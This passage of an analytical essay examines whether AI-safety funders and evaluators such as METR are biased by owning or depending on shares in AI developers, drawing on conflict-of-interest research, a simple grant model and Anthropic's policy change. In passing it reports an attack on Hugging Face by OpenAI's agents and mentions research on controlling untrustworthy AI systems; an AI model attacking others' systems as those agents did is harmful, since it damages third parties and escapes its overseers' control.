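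Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Real lawyers' predictions also lean towards their own side, but Spamann (2024) points out that lawyers choose which side to work for. A lawyer may take a case because she already thinks it is strong. The same problem arises with Anthropic's early investors. Some bought shares because they already thought the company was unusually careful, so their good opinion of it is weak evidence that the shares have biased them.

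Auditors resemble grantmakers more closely than litigants do, because their job is to judge somebody else's work impartially. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

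That difference is modest, and the gap between the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the experimenters had done very little to create a bias. They only told the auditors who their imaginary client was, and no real client stood to gain or lose. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

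### How much people notice

The psychologist Jason Dana argues that people can weigh evidence in a biased way without knowing it. This is mostly right, though people seem to notice some of their bias.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four to negotiate the sale of an invented company. The buyer and the seller each had an agent, who advised them and then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Agents had a reason to drop any bias, because they earned a bonus if this estimate came close to that of a panel of eight professors, who had valued the company at $14 million.

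Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When the experimenters asked agents how far their role had shifted their estimates, the average answers from the two sides accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

The agents' pay made no detectable difference to their private estimates. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and others hoped for a reward from the client afterwards. In a third experiment, agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than agents who never met them. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias them. However, each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or of knowing the client. The payments were also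 only a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a few billion.

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. Negotiators whom Babcock and colleagues told about it expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Requiring people to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating worked better. In an experiment with 98 business students, the average gap between the two sides' guesses at the award was about $4,700 in pairs that had to do this and $21,800 in the rest. Only 4 per cent of the pairs that made lists failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

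A grantmaker could copy this exercise by writing out the best case for a proposal before rejecting it. It might help her less than it helped the students, who may have taken the instruction as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

People can also accept a conflict of interest because they have a good excuse. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein surveyed medical residents about gifts from industry. Of those who read a possible justification for taking the gifts, 60.3 per cent found them acceptable, although most said they disagreed with the justification, according to *Behavioral Economics in Action*, a news item from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Many shareholders in AI developers have a much better excuse than the residents did, because they have promised the money from their shares to charity.

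Small compromises may add up over time. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction". In its example, an auditor lets a client use a borderline accounting practice one year. The next year she allows something slightly worse, because objecting would mean admitting that she had been too lenient before. By the fourth year she is helping to hide what the client is doing. A grant officer who dismisses one critic of a developer as unserious could likewise find it awkward to fund a similar critic later. The theory draws on other people's experiments, and the paper does not test it.

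If bias works like this, investigators will rarely find documents that prove it. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for such proof against auditors who also sold consulting to the companies they audited. The industry replied that nobody had shown that a single audit was tainted. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors thought this was the wrong test, because bias in a particular audit is nearly impossible to prove, just as it is nearly impossible to prove that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

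The analogy with smoking is only partly fair. Researchers could show that smoking was dangerous because smokers as a group got far more cancer, whereas studies of whether consulting fees biased audits reached conflicting results. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. They may have been right, but that is a reason for caution and doesn't show that the auditors were biased.

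### Why AI grants leave room for bias

People seem to be more biased when a question is complicated. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that in simulated strikes, background information about the dispute made negotiators' views of a fair outcome more self-serving. More information gives each side more facts to choose from.

AI grants fit this description well. A grantmaker has to estimate how much a project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and intelligent people still disagree about whether some past grants, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, helped at all. A grantmaker who turns down a good project will probably never find out, whereas an auditor sometimes learns that she was wrong when a company corrects its accounts.

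Ambiguity also leaves room for other biases, such as favouring friends, fashionable methods or people who agree with the grantmaker about how dangerous AI is. Evidence that AI grants depend heavily on personal judgement would therefore not show that anyone's shares had biased those grants.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a study's funder has an interest in the result. In 2017 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

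| What the studies reported | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

If half of the independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 67 per cent of the sponsored ones did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful, because its interval runs from far fewer favourable results in sponsored studies to far more.

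In a university press release, which Medical Xpress republished as *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, calls this "definitive evidence" of bias. That is a stronger claim than the review's own quality ratings of moderate and low support. Some of the difference may also arise because companies pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, which would give sponsored trials better results even if everyone involved were impartial.

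But that explanation is incomplete, because the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with the studies' own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Choosing promising drugs would improve both results and conclusions, but it would not lead anyone to claim more than the results supported. This finding comes from only six papers, but it suggests that sponsorship affects how people interpret evidence as well as which drugs they test.

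The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of research quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). Bero told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases". A safety funder therefore cannot show that its money is harmless just by pointing to its grantees' careful work.

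### How funders shape a field without falsifying anything

A sponsor can influence research at nearly every stage. It can choose a question likely to produce a good result for its product, or compare a new drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the existing treatment. It can also analyse the data in several ways and publish the most favourable analysis. Contracts may give it a say over what academics publish, and *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017), a commentary on the Cochrane review, describes agreements that limit authors' independence as common. The published research as a whole can mislead even if each number in it is accurate.

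In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group, commissioned Harvard researchers to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Decades later, historians found from its correspondence that the foundation had set the review's objective, supplied articles and seen drafts. In the review, published in 1967, the researchers blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar and did not mention the foundation's role. They may well have believed this already, in which case the foundation only had to choose researchers who agreed with it.

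Picking people can change a field even if no researcher ever changes her mind. Suppose that 50 researchers think well of a developer's approach to safety and 50 are sceptical. If a funder renews 80 per cent of grants to the first group and 60 per cent to the second, then after three rounds:

50 × 0.8³ ≈ 26 supporters

50 × 0.6³ ≈ 11 sceptics

Supporters make up about 70 per cent of those who remain, and newcomers will learn the subject mostly from them. The funder could defend almost every individual decision. Anyone with the full records could see the gap of 20 percentage points in renewal rates, but few outsiders have those records. The gap would not prove bias either, because the sceptics' projects might have been worse.

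Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla applied this reasoning to AI in 2021 by comparing large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used research money to look responsible, influence universities, steer which questions scientists studied and find sympathetic academics. The comparison makes such influence plausible but does not measure how much funding changed researchers' conclusions.

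In 2025 Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared safety and reliability papers on generative AI from five large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with those from six American universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using the models. This difference in research agendas might reflect commercial interests, but it might also arise because companies have the newest models and are therefore well placed to test them. The study compared employers, so it doesn't directly show how owning shares affects a foundation.

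### What carries over to a safety funder

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own product can earn a great deal from a good result. A grant for AI safety will seldom have much effect on a developer's share price. Suppose Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares worth $14 billion, the top of the plausible range, and is considering a critical research project with one chance in 10,000 of taking 10 per cent off the price. The expected loss is:

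0.0001 × 0.1 × $14 billion = $140,000

That is a small sum for donors who have given away billions. The incentive would be larger for a direct investigation of the company or a campaign for a new law, but for most research grants it is hard to believe anyone is deliberately protecting the share price.

Loyalty, friendship and access may matter more than money. The agents in Moore's study favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. *All Gifts Large and Small* (Katz, Caplan and Merz, 2003) cites considerable evidence that gifts of negligible value can influence their recipients, although professional guidelines let doctors accept pens and coffee from drug companies. Such gifts are worth too little to give doctors a financial reason to prescribe a drug, so the influence presumably comes from goodwill or a wish to return the favour.

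People who fund AI safety often have close ties to developers. Some have shared houses with developers' staff or married them. Funders may also need to stay on good terms with a developer to learn what it is planning or to get their grantees access to its models. These ties could all remain even if a funder sold every share it owned.

The experiments on agents also bear on programme officers who own no shares but work for donors who do. Like the agents on a flat fee, they gain nothing directly when the person they work for profits, but they might still come to see things from that person's point of view. The parallel is imperfect because an agent's job was to help the client get a good price, whereas a programme officer's job is to reduce the danger from AI, which her donors presumably want too. If she absorbs anything from them, it may be their opinions about which developers are careful,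 and they could hold those opinions without owning shares.

Another difference is that participants in the experiments knew which answer favoured their side. A seller's agent, for example, wanted a high valuation. A funder with Anthropic shares may not know whether stricter regulation would hurt the company or help it by hurting its rivals more, and she cannot favour her own interest, even unconsciously, without some idea of what it is.

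None of the studies described here involved a safety funder that owned shares in a developer. Researchers could test such a funder directly if they had access to the proposals it had received, including those it rejected. They could remove the names, ask reviewers without stakes to score the proposals, and check whether those that threatened the developer had been rejected more often than others with similar scores.

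Even then, the foundation might have disliked those proposals for the same reasons that led its donors to buy the shares. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by following the same donors as their stakes rose and fell in value. The swings in Anthropic's share price just after its listing, for example, probably had little to do with any donor's views on safety. But a single donor makes few large grants in a year, so a clear answer would require data on many donors, probably over several years.

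## Whether a stake pushes a funder toward or away from safety

A simple model of a single grant shows how a stake could change a funder's decision in either direction. An impartial funder makes the grant if its benefit to the mission, *m*, exceeds its cost, *c*. Both are in dollars, so *m* is the most the funder would willingly pay for what the grant achieves. A funder with a conflict of interest also gives some weight to its shares, and makes the grant if:

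m + λ·S·v > c

*S* is the value of the stake, and *v* is the proportional change in the developer's value that the funder should expect from the grant. The weight λ (lambda) is how much the funder cares about a dollar of share value compared with a dollar of benefit to the mission. The funder ignores its shares if λ is 0 and cares about the two equally if λ is 1.

### One grant, worked both ways

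Take the invented foundation again, with its $4 billion of shares and the evaluator's request for $3 million. Suppose the investigation is worth $3.5 million to the mission. As before, it has one chance in a hundred of taking 10 per cent off the share price, which is an expected fall of 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a clean report adds about 0.05 per cent. Overall, *v* is about −0.05 per cent, and the expected loss on the shares is:

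0.0005 × $4 billion = $2 million

An impartial foundation would pay, because $3.5 million is more than $3 million. The conflicted one pays only if, in millions of dollars:

3.5 − 2λ > 3, so λ < 0.25

The funder therefore turns down a worthwhile grant if it gives a dollar of share value more than a quarter of the weight it gives a dollar of benefit to the mission.

Now suppose another applicant wants $3 million for research that would make the developer's models more reliable and raise its value by 0.05 per cent. The research is worth only $2.5 million to the mission, so an impartial foundation would refuse. The conflicted foundation pays if:

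2.5 + 2λ > 3, so λ > 0.25

The funder breaks even at the same weight as before. Above that weight, it wastes money on safety research, and an outsider who judged it by its safety spending would think well of it.

This can happen without anyone at the foundation thinking about the share price. A programme officer who has come to trust the developer might estimate that the investigation is worth $2.9 million and reject it on its merits, which has the same effect as a λ of 0.3. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this possibility for the whole movement. Effective altruists are used to asking whether an organisation is cost-effective, but may struggle to ask whether their donors' financial interests have shaped what they count as cost-effective.

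### When counting the shares is good stewardship

Promising the shares to charity does not make λ zero, because the shares pay for future grants. Suppose a funder cares only about the mission and makes every grant that is worth more than it costs. Its least valuable grants are then worth roughly what they cost, so a dollar less in a future budget means about a dollar less value for the mission. A selfless funder that spent all its money on AI safety could therefore put λ near 1 and refuse the investigation.

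An honest estimate of λ is probably well below 1. Future money will do less good if there are too few strong projects to absorb it, which could easily happen once Anthropic's donors can sell their shares. Lost money that would have gone to malaria nets should not count, since the programme officer has to judge only the danger from AI. If another funder would pay for the investigation anyway, refusing to fund it would not protect the share price.

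Suppose these considerations bring the unbiased value of λ down to 0.2. The grant is then worth $3.1 million after allowing for the shares, and the foundation should make it. If slight loyalty to the developer raises λ to 0.3, the grant's value drops to $2.9 million and the foundation refuses. No outsider could tell these two weights apart, and the foundation probably couldn't either.

It is easier to check whether a funder is consistent. A good steward would choose the weight before seeing any proposals and apply it to all its investments, so it would worry as much about a grant that might hurt its shares in a supermarket as about one that might hurt its shares in an AI developer. It would also consider selling, because a sale at a fair price leaves its expected wealth unchanged and reduces *S* to zero, so it can judge the investigation on its merits. A funder that could sell but keeps the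 shares and then turns down critics to protect their value is a poor steward. A funder still under a lock-up has a better excuse because it can't yet sell.

### What would move the share price

Since *v* can be positive or negative, the direction of any bias depends on what the grant would bring about.

A binding pause on training more powerful models would probably reduce Anthropic's value a great deal. The company would save money on training and its rivals would have to pause too, but investors are paying for rapid growth. If a pause took 20 per cent off the share price, the hypothetical foundation would lose $800 million. Even with a λ of 0.01, that loss would offset $8 million of benefit to the mission. But a grant to a pause campaign will rarely decide whether a pause happens. If it raised the chance by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be only $80,000. A stake therefore gives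 a funder little financial reason to refuse a small campaign, but a strong one to resist a pause that it could bring about itself.

Whether a stake makes a funder favor a pause also depends on which company would pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his essay on Anthropic's change of policy, Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see one company's pause as an opportunity. By the same logic, someone who owns only Anthropic shares might welcome a pause at OpenAI.

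Rules can help a developer if they burden its rivals more. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, makes developers of the most powerful models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had published such a plan in 2023, so complying took little extra work. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar plans within months, according to Anthropic (2026), so the law probably gave Anthropic little advantage over its largest competitors. Letting the government block dangerous models would be riskier for Anthropic, because it would affect the most advanced developers first.

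Critical reports also differ in how they affect the value of a funder's stake. Evidence that Anthropic's security was careless would probably lower its share price, but evidence that its newest model could help hackers might also show customers how capable the model is. A damaging report about OpenAI could send customers to Anthropic, so a funder with Anthropic shares might be especially eager to fund investigations into OpenAI's failings, and it would look committed to scrutinizing AI developers.

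A reputation for safety is good for business. Companies that buy AI models want them to behave predictably, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a developer that seems careful. Grants for research that makes models more honest or harder to misuse can help any developer that adopts the results.

The likely effects also depend on whether the funder owns one developer or several:

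| What the grant helps to bring about | Anthropic shares only | Shares in all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that binds everyone | Large loss | Large loss |
| A pause by OpenAI alone | Gain | Unclear |
| A rule that Anthropic already meets | Small gain or none | Close to zero |
| A report of carelessness at Anthropic | Loss | Smaller loss, as rivals gain customers |
| Research that makes models more reliable | Gain if Anthropic uses it | Gain |

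A stake in Anthropic thus gives a funder reasons to support some kinds of safety work and avoid others. A biased funder could spend more on safety than an impartial one and still neglect the projects most likely to restrain the company.

### Three views of the bias

Many critics inside the AI-safety community think stakes make funders go easier on AI developers. LessWrong readers debated a related question in comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One estimated that around 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had moved to a strategy of testing models and getting companies to make conditional promises, instead of pressing governments for direct limits on AI. Another thought this overstated the shift, since many people had been working on technical ways to reduce the risk. The strategy suited people with shares because it let development continue, but it also suited anyone who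 believed, as Karnofsky does, that governments had almost no interest in immediate limits.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a former employee of the funder who accepted Anthropic shares planned to stay comfortable with leaving the company and with the shares losing value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone whose job involved assessing Claude's character would take shares at all. Being able to afford the loss probably lowers λ, but the loss would still be unwelcome.

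Others think stakes reward funders for raising alarm about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, or getting rules that serve its own interests. Bass, posting as kevinnbass (2026), extended the accusation to funders. He described a "self-amplifying feedback loop" in which a rising share price pays for more alarm, which creates excitement about Anthropic's models and demand for regulation that would favour the company. He also claimed that evaluators such as METR cannot risk disrupting Anthropic's growth.

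These claims are compatible, because a funder could encourage fear of AI in general while being lenient toward Anthropic. But Bass's argument depends on alarm raising Anthropic's value, and his evidence for this is weak. He points out that Moskovitz's stake grew from $500 million to $7.7 billion in about 16 months, but Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, which would have raised its value anyway. Bass also warns that the alarm may slow American AI until China wins. That outcome would probably be terrible for Anthropic's shareholders.

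A third view is that stakes barely influence funders, or that funders act against their own financial interests. Karnofsky supports a pause, as well as policies he expects will lower the value of his wife's shares, which fits this view. Most grants are also expected to have little effect on the share price. But decisions such as whether a company itself pauses could have a huge effect on it.

### Safety budgets that follow AI valuations

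A stake can also change how much a funder gives, whatever its motives. Ransohoff valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Her estimate of $37 billion a year in new giving assumes that they spend 10 per cent annually. She thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors also spent faster. At doubled valuations, 10 per cent would be $74 billion, and donors would have to spend about 13.5 per cent to reach $100 billion. If valuations halved, 10 per cent would be $18.5 billion.

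These sums cover every cause, but AI safety has few other large donors, so swings in funding would affect it more than health or education. TNW's conclusion that outside scrutiny of AI developers is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" is more a forecast than a description of past grants. The article's main example is Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, but most of Coefficient's money until then had come from Facebook shares.

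The next such grant may depend much more on AI shares. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said he had basically no idea how large Coefficient would become, because Anthropic's donors are "just [a] bunch of individuals".

Funding tied to AI valuations often arrives when it is needed. If AI advances quickly and developers profit, both the danger and the safety budget grow, and if AI disappoints investors, both shrink. The link fails if AI shares crash because something has gone badly wrong, and *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations may be most needed then. It rejects, on the technical evidence, the reply that AI shares would most likely fall because AI had turned out less powerful than expected. The disagreement is about how well AI will go, which can't be resolved from share prices so far.

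Campaigners want to slow AI development partly to give researchers time to make it safe. If a slowdown also cut developers' valuations, there would be less money for that research just when researchers had more time to do it. Safety organisations funded by AI wealth therefore have a reason to be wary of a slowdown, even if none of their staff own shares. Bass is more convincing here than in his claim that alarm raises the share price, because growth at Anthropic probably will pay for more warnings about AI, although that does not make the warnings false.

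Some investors might create this link deliberately. Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, called the strategy "mission hedging". AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of an anti-smoking foundation that buys tobacco shares so that it has more money to fight the industry when the industry is doing well. Buying existing shares on the stock market probably does little to help the company, but early investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn gave Anthropic new money. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He reasons that the world needs his donations more when AI advances faster, but concedes that the policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* found that a simple basket of AI-related shares would have a correlation of at most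 0.3 with AI progress, where 1 is a perfect match, and that a diversified portfolio usually looked better. Its forecasts date from 2022, when no leading AI start-up was listed, so a better hedge may be available now, but using it would also increase a funder's *S* and therefore their conflict of interest.

### Acting against a stake

If stakes strongly bias their holders, shareholders will rarely support policies that would cost them money. Some do support such policies, but this is evidence against a strong bias only if their support could affect the share price. One signature on an open letter has almost no effect on the price, so a person with a high λ could still sign.

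It is not clear that Tallinn was arguing against his own interest when he signed the 2023 pause letter. The letter left developers free to train systems up to the level of GPT-4, which was ahead of Anthropic's models at the time, so a pause might have let the company catch up with OpenAI. Anthropic itself did not sign, which makes it look more as if Tallinn was acting against his interest, but the company said it did not sign petitions as a matter of policy, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

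Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic early, yet Tallinn signed a call for a pause, while Elmore says Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds, has refused to fund PauseAI US. This difference seems to come more from their beliefs than from their stakes, which are similar. Still, each might have been tougher on AI companies if he had held no shares.

Employees with shares have also spoken up. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copies the list of people who had signed a public statement of the same name by 28 July 2026. The list includes 1,134 people from AI companies, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The Anthropic signatories are about a tenth of its staff, and many of them presumably own shares. Hundreds of employees acting together could influence their company, though each could sign knowing that one more name would make little difference. Anthropic also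 attracts people who worry about AI, so the list is weak evidence of how they would have acted without shares.

Funders with no stake in AI would make a better comparison, but they differ from shareholders in other ways. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who worries about AI, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour. He also doubted the company's plans and did not want to seem to endorse them, so his scepticism is no better as evidence than the enthusiasm of those who bought shares. Nobody seems to have compared foundations that own AI shares with otherwise similar ones that do not.

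Dario Amodei offered Anthropic's own conduct as evidence when he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, in an exchange that thezvi reprinted. Amodei pointed out that the company had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, while it built better safeguards against hacking. He thought the delay gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists. Calvin listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weakening of the safety policy, and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law.

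Thezvi accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several of them. Amodei himself said someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The Mythos delay is the most persuasive example because the company gave up immediate sales. It suggests that Anthropic's leaders do not always put short-term profit first, although a company that expects to last for decades also has a commercial reason to avoid a disaster.

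Amodei's defence also makes it hard to tell whether a funder's choices come from her beliefs or her shares. He thinks a careful developer can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is among the leaders. A funder who agreed would see a setback for Anthropic as a setback for safety even if she owned no shares in it. In the model, the company's success would be part of *m*, and she would make many of the same choices as a shareholder.

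### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its pledge to pause. Earlier versions implied that it would delay training or releasing a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds risk reports every three to six months and nonbinding public safety goals. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year.

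In his essay, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models crossing the next danger thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and he saw no realistic way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He expected rivals to carry on and thought the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments to stop them, so Anthropic would have given up its position for little benefit.

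Karnofsky also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lists the same incentive among the justifications for the change. In the model, the pledge attached a large negative *v* to an honest finding of danger. Removing the pledge reduces that penalty, but it also means that Anthropic no longer has to stop when it finds danger.

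Critics say Anthropic broke a promise that would have been expensive to keep. One commenter on LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another said that people had based career decisions on it. A third was astonished that so many long replies ignored the money, since Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, as was Karnofsky through his marriage. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally. thezvi also describes abandoned commitments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made them.

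There is some evidence that Karnofsky has been consistent. In 2023 he worked with METR on the original idea, and METR's outline included an escape clause in case less careful developers kept going. But he was already married by then, so this work doesn't rule out the marriage's influence on his views.

His general approach can also be read both ways. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because he thinks excessively costly measures cause a backlash against safety. This approach counts the company's losses against a safety measure. Good stewardship might give him reason to do that, and a family stake worth billions would too.

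Karnofsky's support for a worldwide pause doesn't settle the matter either. A worldwide pause would preserve Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, whereas a pause by Anthropic alone would let them overtake it. An Anthropic shareholder would therefore have an extra reason to oppose a unilateral pause, but an impartial person who thought that less careful developers would take the lead could easily oppose it too. Karnofsky also had no power to order a worldwide pause. He did have real influence over the pledge, the decision where he could have cost his family the most money, and he took the side that protected the value of the shares.

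Outsiders can check his explanation against Anthropic's future risk reports. He expects the company to find it easier to be honest in them now that an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause, so it should acknowledge serious danger more readily as its models grow more powerful. Continued findings of low risk would be harder to interpret, because the risk might really be low, but it would count against his explanation if outside reviewers repeatedly judged the reports too optimistic.

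## Whether evaluators paid by stakeholding donors are independent

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, has usually been the outside reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports. It measures how long and complicated a task an AI agent can finish without human help, reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe, and investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research group, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

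According to a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR did not want anyone to think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had been informal pilots. Later, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. He named METR as an example, committed Anthropic to the plan and compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

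A bank supervisor works for the government, whereas METR lives mainly on donations, so people began to ask who its donors were.

### Bass's chain of money

Two days after Amodei's proposal, Bass (2026) wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He meant that money reaches it by this route:

Anthropic shares → Good Ventures → Coefficient Giving → METR

He argued that METR cannot afford to disrupt Anthropic's growth, because the organisations that fund METR would go under if Anthropic did.

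It is plausible that Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, although public records do not confirm it. Bass also claimed that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, which is doubtful even on his own figure of $7.7 billion. If the $10.1 billion in the foundation's latest tax filing does not include them, their share of the total is:

$7.7 billion ÷ ($7.7 billion + $10.1 billion) ≈ 43 per cent

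Nobody disputes that Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's largest source of money.

The evidence for a funding link between Coefficient Giving and METR is weak. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on METR's published list of donors, which includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so their absence is not conclusive. But METR thanks several individual donors by name, and it would be odd to do that while omitting a large direct grant from the best-known funder in the field.

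Some of Coefficient's money seems to have reached METR indirectly. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR's team. The centre also did theoretical research, so it is unclear how much of the money supported evaluations.

More recently, money from Coefficient Giving may have reached METR through RAND, a large American research institute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a widely shared Substack post, writes that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. RAND could easily have chosen METR without prompting, because the two had already worked together on a project that the Audacious Project funded, and few organisations do this kind of testing.

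In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. If the $10 million from RAND was part of this and no other money came from Coefficient, Coefficient was behind 14 per cent of the total. Suppose that Anthropic's shares then became worthless and Good Ventures cut all its giving in proportion to its losses. METR would lose:

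0.14 × 0.43 ≈ 0.06

That is 6 per cent of its donations, a loss that would be unwelcome but hardly fatal. Bass's claim that METR cannot afford to hurt Anthropic is much too strong if it rests on this chain.

### The donors Bass left out

Other routes from Anthropic shareholders to METR are shorter than the one Bass described. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and most of that fund's money comes from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Schmidt Sciences is the charity of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. He invested in the same round, but it is unclear whether he still owns the shares.

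These donations may be small. Epoch AI, a research group that is also funded by grants and publishes the amounts, received $646,000 in two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. If METR received a similar sum, it was less than 1 per cent of the $71 million. But METR's list does not rule out a much larger sum.

The money from Longview Philanthropy is harder to trace because it came from pooled funds, which combine many donors' money and let Longview's staff choose the grants. METR's rule bars it from accepting donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. If an Anthropic engineer gave to a general fund at Longview, some of her money could reach METR without her directing it there. It is unclear whether the rule covers this case, but it probably should, because newly rich Anthropic employees are likely to turn to advisers such as Longview.

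The donors' interests also differ from METR's. A shareholder who gives to METR could want a tough evaluator, and no published evidence shows that Tallinn, Schmidt or Longview has tried to influence a report. METR's range of donors gives it some protection, since Pew and Packard have no obvious reason to care whether METR upsets Anthropic. The degree of protection depends on how much each donor gives, which METR could publish.

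### Free models and continued access

METR has not accepted cash from AI companies, but it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that the ones METR uses would be worth many millions of dollars.

METR acknowledged in *FYI*, a fundraising post that seems to date from 2025, that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". As an example, it said that several developers were giving it free access to their models for research even when it was not evaluating them.

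An evaluator cannot test Claude without using it, and it makes little sense for METR to pay Anthropic to look for faults in Claude. But METR also receives free tokens for other research, and it could now buy at least some of those with its $71 million. Anthropic can withdraw its tokens at any time, which gives it more direct leverage over METR than the value of a donor's shares does.

Access to a company's staff and records matters even more, because evaluators can't get it elsewhere. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters report in The Indian Express).

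### Friends and former colleagues

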